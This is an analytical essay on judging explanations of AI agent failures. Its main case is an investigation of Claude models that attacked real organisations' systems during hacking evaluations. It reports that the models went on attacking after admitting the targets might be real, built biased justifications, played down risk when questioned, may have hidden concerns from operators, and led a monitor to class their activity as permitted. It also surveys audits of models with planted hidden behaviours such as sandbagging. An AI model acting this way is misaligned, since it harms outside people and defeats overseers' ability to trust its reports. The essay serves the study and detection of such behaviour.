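An investigator can find every harmful step in a transcript, read the agent's own reasons for taking it, and still explain the behavior wrongly. For example, on July 30, 2026, Anthropic relied on what Claude models had written about their situation to explain why they had attacked real computer systems. It then tested that explanation and withdrew it on September 9.

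### The first explanation

Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and an unreleased research model were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional organization's computers to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Their prompts said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. Each model then broke into real organizations' systems.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) said the models had falsely believed that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. It called this belief arguably reasonable given their prompts. It classed the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, though it also said the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behavior.

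That account already contained a reason to doubt the explanation. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided that it must be in a simulation, partly because the system clock showed 2026, which was the correct year. Anthropic said the model had "convinced itself", but still treated the belief as sincere and as the reason for what it did next.

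The company had begun its review only a week before it published. AISI was more cautious when it reported a separate incident involving Mythos 5 on August 4. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI's researchers were not yet sure how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

By August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described two alignment failures as preliminary findings, and the September assessment kept both. One is biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify what the model is doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

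The researchers found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading. They concluded that its stated belief was poorly supported by the evidence and didn't adequately explain its actions.

### Judging the evidence one piece at a time

To check whether Mythos 5 could recognize signs of the real internet, the researchers had fresh instances of it judge each tool output from the incident in isolation. They did the same with the research model, using the part of its run where it spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real.

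| Treatment of the tool outputs | Mythos 5 | Research model |
|---|---|---|
| Original run took them as signs of a real system | 1% | 31% |
| Original run called them ambiguous | Not reported | 24% |
| Original run took them as simulated | 72% | 38% |
| Original run didn't address the question | 27% | 7% |
| Fresh instances took them as signs of a real system | 79% | 66% |

Anthropic infers that each model could read the evidence correctly and that the context of the run biased its reading.

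Part of the gap arises because the researchers asked the fresh instances directly whether the outputs were real, while the original models could ignore the question. Among outputs that the original run clearly called real or simulated, Mythos 5 called fewer than 2% real and the research model called 45% real. The gap is still very large for Mythos 5, but it shrinks from 35 percentage points to about 21 for the research model.

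The test also lacks a control. Simulated systems in these exercises are supposed to look realistic, so fresh instances might call many of their outputs real too. If they called simulated outputs real 70% of the time, a score of 79% on the real systems would show little ability to tell the two apart. The researchers could have checked this with outputs from the part of the exercise that really was simulated, but they don't report doing so.

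### Whether the context justified the difference

Even with that control, the gap wouldn't prove bias. The original run had information the fresh instances lacked, including a prompt saying there was no internet access. A reasonable reader with that information should need more evidence before deciding a system is real.

Bayes' rule shows how much difference this can make:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

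The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the system is real than if it is simulated. Suppose the ratio for a security certificate is five. A fresh instance that starts with even odds ends up 83% confident that the system is real. An instance that starts 99% confident that the system is simulated ends up about 5% confident that it is real. The two instances reach opposite conclusions even though they give the certificate the same weight.

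The second instance should still change its mind if such evidence keeps arriving. Three independent pieces of equal strength would make it 56% confident that the system is real. But the pieces may not be independent, because a simulation good enough to imitate one feature of the internet could probably imitate others. A model that has accepted the idea of a very elaborate simulation can therefore discount each new realistic detail without making an obvious error.

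The prompt could justify Mythos 5's initial skepticism, and perhaps some of its persistence, but not its growing certainty that it was in a simulation while the evidence pointed the other way. Anthropic found this growing certainty by pausing the run at many points and asking the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its harmful plan, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. By action 250 this had fallen to around 15%, and it was near zero when the model carried out the plan more than a thousand actions later.

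The model's own text had also been accumulating, and in much of it the model called the environment a simulation. Treating those statements as evidence would count the same guess many times. Compaction can make this worse by turning a guess into a stated fact. In AISI's incident, the compaction summary referred to real people as "personas", so the model would have read its own assumption as background information.

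### A second incident with the misleading words removed

AISI's study of that incident tests the excuse that the summary was at fault. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious, it attacked a software developer who had nothing to do with the exercise.

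Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rewrote the summary in neutral terms and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the developer was a real outsider. They either let Mythos 5 continue in a simulated environment or stopped to ask it about the situation. After about four clarifications, it said more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section explicitly forbidding the attack, it still continued in three of 25.

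Mythos 5 became more likely to say that the developer was simulated as it spent more turns on the attack. To check whether anything that happened during the continued runs could have justified this change, Claude Opus 5 read the tool calls and results from the 25 runs, without Mythos 5's reasoning, and judged whether they supported a connection between the developer and the exercise. It found evidence against a connection in 18 runs, no net evidence in six, and evidence for a connection in one.

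This is stronger evidence of bias than the test with isolated outputs, because it measures which way the new evidence pointed, regardless of how likely a simulation was to begin with. The result depends on another Claude model's reading, and the environment was simulated. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility of simulated tool results in only 9% of runs, so flaws in the simulation probably don't explain the trend.

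Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of argument they considered clearly invalid. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the developer must be part of the exercise because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers have such a file. Other arguments were circular: the exercise had to be solvable and Mythos 5 had found only this route, so the designers must have intended it.

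All of the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that let the attack continue. The researchers take this as a sign of motivated reasoning, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the conclusion was false and arguments for a false conclusion are more likely to be bad. It matters more that Mythos 5 produced more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, which a general lack of ability does not explain well.

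### Asking a paused model what it thinks

Depending on when someone interrupted the original Mythos 5 run, they could have accurately quoted the model to report either that it understood the risk (near action 80) or that it had no idea of the risk (near action 1,000).

When Anthropic described a question as a private note that operators wouldn't read, the share of Mythos 5's answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. This suggests that Mythos 5 may have been holding back concerns from people. It was slightly less likely to acknowledge harm just after a dangerous action (13%) than after other actions (17%), but that difference is too small to conclude much from.

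Confronting Mythos 5 about a risk it had admitted often made its answer worse, because it then played down the risk. In one case, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. The researchers asked why it was proceeding, given that it had said it wouldn't attack a real target. It called the 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowered the figure to 1% or 2%. Across all the cases in which it had admitted some possibility of harm, this kind of question led it to retreat from the admission 56% of the time and to stop or reduce its actions only 7% of the time.

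The research model was far more willing to criticize itself. After it deliberated about whether the internet was real, the researchers told it that it had accepted evidence of a simulation and explained away evidence against it, and asked whether this was biased. The model conceded at least some bias in every answer, conceded it fully in 60%, and in 28% also changed its conclusion to say that the internet was real.

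That question suggests to the model that it was biased. Wu found that models usually gave in when told to reconsider a choice, whether or not they had chosen badly, so a model's agreement that it was biased is weak evidence that it was. The researchers could have accused the model of the opposite bias to see whether it agreed with that too, or asked the same question about a transcript with sound reasoning.

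Opus 4.7 changed its answers in a similar way. In 75% of cases, it said it was authorized to access the real company's system. When the researchers asked who had authorized it and whether the authorization covered a real company, it always conceded that it had no permission. This concession is more credible because the researchers asked about a specific fact that the model could check against its instructions.

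The verdict also depended on which model was asked. The researchers placed the incident transcripts in other models' contexts and asked the same kind of question about bias. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acknowledged bias in nearly every case. Mythos 5 did so about 23% of the time for its own transcript and about 37% of the time for the research model's. Because both rates were low, favoring its own work can't be the whole reason. An investigator who asked only Mythos 5 would usually have received a defense of reasoning that Mythos 5.1 nearly always called biased.

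Even a correct answer to a follow-up question may not describe what the model was considering at the time, because the question directs attention to something the model might otherwise have ignored. In AISI's replications, between 11% and 57% of the runs in which a model attacked contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, depending on the model. Some of the gap between answers and behavior may therefore arise because models don't raise the question themselves. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that the gap depended on the question's wording. Six of seven models often continued an attack that they said would harm a real person, but only three showed a clear gap when asked just whether the developer was real.

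### Changing what Mythos 5 saw

If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed its targets were simulated, weakening that belief should have made it attack less. Anthropic tested this at two points early in the run, when the model was still exploring and when it was about to commit to its plan. The researchers edited the preceding tool outputs to make the environment look more real or more fake, then had Mythos 5 continue for five turns.

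At the second point, when the model saw signs of a real system, the share of continuations in which it wrote that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead in about 45% of continuations, whichever evidence it saw. At the first point, it reached outside its test environment in roughly 74% to 89% of continuations, again with no significant difference between conditions.

The model could also contradict itself, writing that it might be on the real internet and then, a few turns later, denying that it might be affecting anyone. The researchers ended some continuations by asking whether its actions might affect real people or systems. Across both points, it acknowledged this possibility in only 17% of its answers after realistic evidence and 10% after unedited outputs, with overlapping margins of error.

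Mythos 5 did abandon the original route in every continuation when the researchers added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet. In 22% of these continuations, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The model's beliefs about the environment may still have mattered, but only past a high threshold. Suppose a model stops only when it is at least 90% sure that its target is real. Raising its confidence from 10% to 60% would change what it writes but not what it does. The main cause of the harm would then be its tolerance for risk, which the explanation "it believed the target was simulated" leaves out. The experiment can't distinguish this possibility from a model forming its opinion to suit its plan, and both could be true.

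A transcript alone could easily suggest the simpler explanation. Anthropic later built simulated exercises similar to the incidents, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. In every harmful run, its reasoning treated either the whole environment or the people and bots in it as fake. The transcripts would show this pattern whether the belief led to the action or the decision to go ahead came first and produced the belief.

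The researchers suspected that Mythos 5 was partly continuing because it had already started. They inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, at different distances before a harmful action:

| Turns between the reminder and the action | Continuations that stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

They call this a momentum effect. The edit may exaggerate it, because the model originally took the intervening turns without seeing any reminder. Once the researchers inserted one, the model appeared in the transcript to have already ignored an instruction, which could have made it more likely to do so again.

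All of these edits have limits. The researchers couldn't reproduce the original environment perfectly, and they kept the earlier part of each transcript, which already contained questionable behavior. They therefore learned much more about why Mythos 5 continued from a given point than about what would have happened in a fresh run.

### One model whose stated reason held up

Opus 4.7's reasoning was a better guide. It had found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, recognized that the company was real, and assumed it was part of the exercise anyway. If that assumption caused the attack, evidence that the company was real should have made no difference, and evidence that the model lacked permission should have stopped the attack.

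| Edit to the transcript | Any contact with the real system | More than reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| Record showing an established business | 67% | 17% |
| Notice on the system saying access is not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| Message from the user prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

"More than reading" here covers changing data, scanning the system and trying to get past its access controls. The results fit what Opus 4.7 had written. They support a different remedy from the one Mythos 5 needs, since a clear statement of scope might well have prevented this incident. They don't excuse Opus 4.7, which questioned ownership or authorization in only 1.5% of reruns.

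Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 both gave plausible reasons for treating a real target as legitimate. One model's reasons predicted its behavior much better than the other's, but the wording didn't show this, so it took an experiment to find out.

### A lucky stop and a missing exit

The research model eventually recognized a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it. The July account presented this as an encouraging sign because the newest of the three models was the one that stopped. It also warned that these were three isolated incidents and that confidence in a trend would require more testing.

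When Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations, so the original outcome may have been lucky. The model's stated reason did influence whether it stopped, since replacing the company's name with a fictional one, or making other identifying details look fake, reduced the rate to zero. An investigator could correctly learn from the transcript one reason the model might stop, but not how rarely that reason led it to stop.

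A model that rarely ends the attack within ten actions might still end it later. If each stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the chance of stopping within 100 actions would be 1 − 0.945¹⁰, or about 43%. The chance would be much lower if a model that ignores the evidence once tends to keep ignoring it. The researchers don't know which is closer to the truth.

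With another edit, the researchers identified a cause that would have been hard to notice in the transcript. The research model's original target had shut down automatically partway through the exercise, leaving the model with a task it couldn't complete. The researchers changed the instructions so that the model could end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. It quit within four turns every time when they resumed the run just after the target had shut down, but within ten turns 40% of the time when they resumed after the model had deliberated about the internet.

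The lack of an exit is the kind of cause that Nisbett and Wilson thought people tend to overlook, because it is something that didn't happen. The problem was easier to see in a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to end an impossible task, but a software fault prevented it, and it tried seven more times during the run.

### What the activation readings added

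The researchers also looked for doubts that Mythos 5 hadn't written down. They used a natural-language autoencoder and the template lens, which measures how closely an internal state resembles those that usually come before a particular word.

The template lens detected signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences. The autoencoder's descriptions indicated that something was real during 44 of the 234 actions (19%) in which the model explicitly referred to a simulation.

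These results could mean that Mythos 5 had unspoken doubts. But the autoencoder can confabulate, and "real" is ambiguous here. If it describes a payment page as real, that might mean the page belonged to an actual company, or only that it loaded and worked. It would help to know how often the same descriptions appear when a model correctly says it is in a simulation.

The researchers also applied the autoencoder to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. In 103 of them (4%), the autoencoder's descriptions consistently mentioned rationalization, such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that these answers were arguments for continuing, so the tool may have been describing the text rather than revealing a hidden motive. For the research model, the researchers found such signals in 10 of the 210 answers in which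 it continued the task, and no reliable ones in answers in which it chose to stop. Here too, the tool may have been describing the text.

The company calls the readings inconclusive on their own. That is consistent with CHIVE, where activation-reading tools added nothing to what predictors could learn from a transcript. If the researchers had used these readings to overturn the July explanation, they would have replaced one doubtful account of the model's beliefs with another.

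### Looking for the cause in training

The experiments on the transcripts couldn't show why Mythos 5 reasoned this way, so Anthropic searched the model's training data. It found mild forms of biased reasoning, such as a model deciding that a shortcut was technically within the rules. These appeared in 3.4% of episodes early in Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for completing tasks, and in 2.0% near the end. If the rewards had been teaching the behavior directly, it should have become more common.

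In a closer match, a model excused reckless or dishonest behavior on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. This appeared in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, mostly in faulty computer-use tasks that had no available solution. It was more common in Mythos 5 than in most other recent models, but it also declined during training. Those tasks really were simulated, so a model could have learned from experience that an environment it is unsure about is usually fake.

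Anthropic found no single root cause, but it did find a way to reduce the behavior. Starting from the same partly trained version of Mythos 5, researchers continued training with more exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is blocked. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher is worse, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic had left early versions of such exercises out of the released model's training and now considers that a mistake. Their absence probably contributed to the problem, although a treatment that reduces a behavior doesn't show what caused it.

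### Which evidence Anthropic trusts most

Anthropic says it still trusts the chain of thought and the answers to follow-up questions more than the edited transcripts or activation readings, because researchers have the most experience interpreting the first two. That ranking is odd, given that a mistaken reading of a chain of thought prompted the investigation. Experience helps a reader notice contradictions, such as Mythos 5 recognizing the real internet and dismissing the idea one action later. But it doesn't independently check whether the stated reason affected the behavior, as the edited transcripts did.

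The company has a better reason for preferring comparisons to single figures. It used language models to classify most of the reasoning, answers and actions, and people couldn't check every label. If a grader is too strict or too lenient, the error should affect an edited transcript and an unedited one about equally, so the difference between them is still informative. The contrast between 79% and 1% is weaker evidence by that standard, because the 79% comes from fresh instances answering a question, while the 1% comes from classifying what the model had written without being asked.

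Graders may also accept the reasoning they are supposed to assess. Mythos 5's chain of thought led an automated monitor to classify the model's activity as permitted. The METR and Redwood investigators had a similar problem when GPT-5.6 Sol adopted the viewpoint of the agents it reviewed. Withholding the reasoning from graders would reduce this influence, but it would also hide the contradictions that helped expose Mythos 5's bias.

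Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give its account of its reasoning. In September, the company announced an agreement for METR to investigate the incidents independently, initially for eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to the transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. As of early December 2026, METR doesn't appear to have published its findings. AISI's study supports the diagnosis of biased reasoning in a separate incident, but AISI worked closely with Anthropic and discussed findings with it. The study's evidence about training is also indirect.

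## Checking explanations against causes known in advance

Anthropic's researchers had no independent record of why Mythos 5 attacked its targets, so they couldn't verify either of their explanations. An experimenter who plants the cause of a behavior knows what it is, and can grade an explainer by whether it names that cause.

Researchers trained a model to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and to treat everyone else normally. Suppose a user tells this model that they work on Anthropic's safety team and asks whether a test they designed is rigorous enough to publish. The test has an obvious flaw, because the user wrote the attacks used in it and will also grade them, but the model only praises the plan. Someone who saw only this transcript would probably conclude that the model flatters people in general. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter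 Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) checked for the planted behavior using a message like this and an otherwise identical one that named OpenAI as the employer.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden behavior, and another team tries to identify it. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 game in which three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. A game can also include models with no hidden behavior, to catch investigators who are too quick to report one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which, during the first phase, investigators wrongly concluded that all three normal models were deliberately underperforming and missed one of the two that were.

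People can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues released in February 2026, uses an AI investigator that starts fresh each game.

The researchers chose 14 behaviors for Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They instilled each behavior in two ways, then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit it. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

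The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and set its instructions, and it usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses, and another language model checked whether any matched the planted behavior. The researchers ran 16 investigations of each model with each of 13 sets of tools, 11,648 in all.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Investigations that named the behavior |
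|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of the same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Text completion makes the model continue plain text outside the chat format. User sampling makes it write the user's next message, and prefilling makes it continue an answer that the investigator has started. These tools helped only when a second model wrote many varied prompts and gave the investigator all the results. Without that help, the investigator did not use text completion at all in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

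Honesty steering, which alters a model's internal states to make it more honest, did the most harm. Steered models often falsely confessed to misalignment, and the investigator wasted effort on these confessions.

The investigator also misread good evidence. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy, a much more familiar fault. An explainer with a complete transcript could make the same mistake.

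### How the behavior got there

The training method made a large difference. Some models learned their behavior from 3,000 demonstrations of it, and others from 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had behaved that way. To discourage confessions, the researchers either trained a model only on good answers that did not reveal its behavior, or also trained it against answers that revealed it.

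Averaged across the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but only 22.2% of the time on models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training. With nine of the 12 extra tools, it did worse on this second group than with ordinary chat alone.

Tools that read or alter internal states showed a similar pattern. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confessing.

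A model trained on documents has learned a written description of its own behavior, which may be easier to elicit than a habit nobody described. Real agents probably pick up bad habits more often from examples and rewards than from descriptions, so the lower figure may be the better guide to real cases. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which kind of training best represents future models.

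### What a correct guess is worth

AuditBench is fairly lenient because it allows ten guesses, while someone explaining a real failure usually offers one cause. An investigator who knew the 14 behaviors and named ten at random would succeed 71% of the time (10 ÷ 14), more often than investigators did with any of the tools. The investigator doesn't receive the list, but it is now public, and a newer model might have seen it in training.

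The grader also has to decide how specific an answer must be. *Distill to Detect* (2026) requires the investigator to name the planted preference itself, such as one for owls or Fanta, and gives no credit for concluding only that the model seems biased. A rule like that would make "it flatters users" wrong in the Anthropic example, because the answer leaves out who gets the flattery.

A planted cause may also have too little effect on a model's behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all their Llama models showed the intended behavior more than the original model did. But when Kane and colleagues screened 13 of the smaller versions, built on Qwen3-14B, only seven clearly showed the intended behavior. An investigator who misses a behavior too weak to see hasn't necessarily made a mistake. *How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that the training should leave a model's other abilities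 intact, because researchers can't learn much about capable models from a damaged one.

Even correct findings can miss the main cause. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe behaviors it has learned. With this adapter, the AuditBench investigator succeeded 59% of the time, about the same as with the best tool in the table. The researchers also tried the adapter on a copy of the model from the 2025 game, which had learned 52 habits that exploited its scoring system. With the adapter, the model described 16 of these habits but never the objective behind them. An explanation of a failed run could likewise correctly list several things the agent did but leave out why it did them.

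The adapter also made false accusations. It reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers from models that underperformed on purpose, and in 15.8% of answers from models with other planted faults. If one model in ten underperformed on purpose, about 19% of these reports would be correct.

Some planted behaviors don't show up in the usual tests. Kane and colleagues built five pairs of models in which one model misbehaved when its instructions suggested that nobody would review its answers, and the other never did. Ten standard attacks, such as prefilling, couldn't tell them apart. The researchers then retrained 5% of each model's adjustable weights on examples of the bad behavior, and the models that already had it were quicker to start showing it everywhere. Another instance reading transcripts in which the trigger never occurred couldn't learn from them that the model had the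 behavior.

AuditBench is therefore only a partial test of how reliably an AI can explain another instance's failure from its transcript. Its investigator can question the model, which an instance given only a transcript can't do, and the investigator has to name a general tendency instead of explaining one failed run.

### Two runs that end in the same wrong payment

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes a test that is closer to a real investigation. An agent is helping with a vacation and has to pay back a friend, Thompson. In one run, the agent's prompt includes an instruction to send money to an account under the name "thompsom", with an m at the end. In the other run, the agent has no such instruction and pays the friend normally. The researchers then change every "thompson" in the record of the second run to "thompsom".

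Both records now show a payment to the same wrong account. The first agent sent it there on purpose, while the second appears to have trusted a misspelled address. An investigator writes a report on each agent, and a third party, which could be a language model, judges what the reports establish. Good reports should incriminate the first agent and clear the second.

Pairs like this expose an explainer with a favorite verdict. Suppose it calls a payment deliberate with probability q, whatever the record contains. Its chance of getting both runs right is

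q × (1 − q)

which is at most 25%, when q is one half. An explainer that always finds a mistake gets half of the runs right but none of the pairs. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects reports of real incidents, tells its classifier to assume an ordinary error when it is unsure. That is a sensible way to avoid false alarms in a survey, but an explainer that relied on it here would fail.

The essay calls its version "hacky" and gives no results for it. The first agent's prompt contains the answer, so the investigator mustn't see that prompt or any reasoning that mentions it. Even without those, the two records differ in an obvious way. The correct spelling appears only in the first, so an investigator could pass just by comparing the payment with the addresses the agent had read. That would be a good reason to clear the second agent, but real cases rarely have such a clear difference.

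A harder version could put both spellings in both records. If the investigator couldn't identify the cause by reading them, they could rerun the agents with a note identifying the friend's account. A confused agent should then pay the friend, while one following the secret instruction should still pay the wrong account.

However, an agent that follows an instruction differs from one with a bad motive of its own. Shkolnikov compares a model following instructions to a person reading out a misleading script that someone else wrote. In one of Shkolnikov's experiments, models played a stock trader who had used inside information. Compared with only giving them a reason to hide this, also telling them how to hide it raised the preference for concealment by 48 percentage points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. An explainer that recognizes a planted instruction might therefore still miss a motive that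 came from training.

### Comparing credited causes with measured ones

In these tests, an explainer either finds the planted cause or doesn't. But many failures have several causes of different sizes, and an explanation can give them the wrong weights. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) developed a measure for this, causal concept faithfulness, in *Walk the Talk?*. It compares how much each feature of a question changes the answer with how often explanations name that feature as an influence.

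In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job and picked the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it picked the candidate who was now the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

The measure has three steps:

1. Edit one feature at a time, ask the model again many times, and calculate how far its answers shift. This is the feature's causal effect.
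2. Count how often the explanations say or imply that the feature mattered.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of numbers. The highest possible score is 1, and a negative score means that the explanations tend to credit the wrong features.

For step 1, Matton and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. For each possible answer, they multiply the new probability by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, then add up the results. If a feature has several edits, its effect is the average divergence across them.

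The invented agent that skipped its tests can show how this works. Suppose it skips them in 60% of runs, and that rewriting the error message lowers this to 10%. The effect of the error message is

0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.6) + 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.4) = −0.18 + 0.73 = 0.55

Two explainers each read the transcript many times and say why the agent skipped the tests. (Matton and colleagues scored models' explanations of their own answers, but the arithmetic is the same.)

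| Feature | Runs that skip the tests after an edit | Causal effect | Explainer A credits it | Explainer B credits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error message | 10% | 0.55 | 20% | 90% |
| Release deadline | 50% | 0.02 | 90% | 40% |
| Small size of the fix | 60% | 0.00 | 40% | 20% |

Explainer A scores −0.70 and explainer B scores 0.97. If someone removed the deadline because A said the agent was rushed, the agent would still skip its tests in half the runs, even though A's explanation is the more natural one.

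The score can also overstate how good an explainer is. One that credited the three features 52%, 50% and 50% of the time would score almost exactly 1, because correlation doesn't measure how large the differences are, yet it would be nearly useless to someone deciding what to fix. MIT CSAIL's *When AIs explain themselves, how can we tell if they're lying?* makes the related point that users may not know what to do with a score like 0.63. Seeing which features the explanations hide is more useful.

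Matton and colleagues tested three models from 2023 and 2024 on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical exams:

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The oldest model scored highest on both, but the margins of error overlap heavily. The individual questions are more informative. In one, GPT-4o had to say whether a rich man or a low-income man, both helping at a bake sale, was "generally incompetent". It nearly always declined to choose and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. When the researchers removed the details about wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help. Wealth had an effect of 0.64, but no explanation mentioned it. Every explanation mentioned the men's tasks, which had an effect of 0.03. The model had probably learned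 to avoid questions that invite a stereotype, which is a good habit, but it gave a different reason for declining.

On a medical question about a young woman who had collapsed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07 on its answers, and never her mental state on arrival, which had an effect of 0.32. A doctor might well find such an explanation convincing.

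Measured effects can be wrong too. GPT-4o wrote the edits in this study and sometimes made errors, and the method can underestimate the effect of a feature that usually occurs with another. Edits can also make the text read strangely. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) tests whether models change their answer once an edit removes their stated objection. The edited text was harder to predict than the original for all the models tested. In the third of cases where the two versions read most alike, one of the main effects was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Some of the apparent effect of a reason may therefore be a reaction to clumsy editing.

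### Four kinds of ground truth

Researchers have graded explanations against four kinds of evidence, which support different conclusions.

| Ground truth | What it can establish | How it can mislead | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | That the explainer agrees with careful readers | The readers may share the explainer's mistaken assumptions, and often disagree with one another | Expert time: about 84 hours for the 184 runs in Who&When |
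| Planted causes | That the explainer can find a cause known to be there | The cause may be too weak, leave unnatural traces, or differ from causes that arise by themselves | Building the cases, which can mean training a model for each one |
| Measured counterfactuals | That changing a feature changes the behavior, and by how much | An edit may change something else as well, or miss causes that work together | Many reruns, and an environment that can be restored |
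| Activation readings | That a model's internal states contain certain information | The information may have no effect on the behavior, and the tool may invent it | Access to the model's internals, and work to filter the output |

Human labels are often the only option for an old incident that nobody can rerun. They work best for questions the transcript answers directly, such as whether the agent ran its tests. They are weakest on motives, because labelers have to infer those from the same text the explainer reads.

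Measured counterfactuals are the most directly useful to someone who wants to prevent a repeat, and researchers can apply them to failures that nobody planned. However, the number of answers needed grows quickly. Testing six features of a single question, with two edits to each, gives 13 versions including the original. At 50 answers per version, that makes 650 answers, which takes little compute for a multiple-choice question but a lot for an agent that works for hours.

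Activation readings alone hardly count as ground truth. Researchers would have to alter the internal state behind a reading and see the behavior change before treating that state as a cause.

An experimenter can combine planting and measuring by planting a cause, removing it to confirm that the behavior goes away, and only then asking an explainer about it. This avoids penalizing the explainer for missing a cause that never affected the behavior.

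### Swapping the outcome

None of these tests checks whether an explanation's tone indicates how accurate it is. The choice-blindness experiments suggest testing this by giving the explainer a transcript in which the agent's decisive action has been replaced with its opposite.

Experiments on people give a reason to check explanations against known causes, because people explained choices they hadn't made in much the same way as choices they had. In 2006, Johansson, Hall and colleagues compared 228 explanations of real choices between faces with 163 explanations of swapped choices that people hadn't noticed, counting hedging words, pauses, laughter and many other features of speech. In the longer explanations, people used slightly more nouns and positive adjectives for faces they had really chosen. Neither difference appeared in the team's earlier experiment, and chance alone would produce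 roughly two significant results in about 50 comparisons. In Wu's experiment with AI responses, people's reasons for swapped choices were also similar to their other reasons in length and timing.

For an AI explainer, the control could work like this:

1. Resample the agent to find a point where it nearly always does the same thing, such as skipping its tests in 29 of 30 runs.
2. Make two transcripts that are identical up to that point. In one the agent skips the tests, and in the other it runs them. Rewrite the action in both, so that the editing doesn't give the false one away.
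3. Show each transcript to a fresh instance and ask why the agent acted as it did.
4. Have raters who don't know which transcript is real judge the explanations for fluency and confidence.

The first step matters because if an agent skips its tests half the time, an explanation of why it ran them or why it skipped them could be correct. When the agent almost never takes the swapped action, a confident account of how the situation led to it is almost certainly wrong. The explainer should hesitate or point out that the action doesn't fit what came before.

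Suppose the raters compare 100 pairs of explanations and pick the more confident one in each. If confidence is unrelated to truth, they should pick the explanation of the real transcript about 50 times, and anything from 40 to 60 could easily be chance. If they pick it 80 times, confidence is some evidence of truth. If the explanations of both versions are equally fluent and confident, that would show that neither quality is evidence of truth in cases like these, and an investigator should ignore both. The explanations of the real transcripts could still be true.

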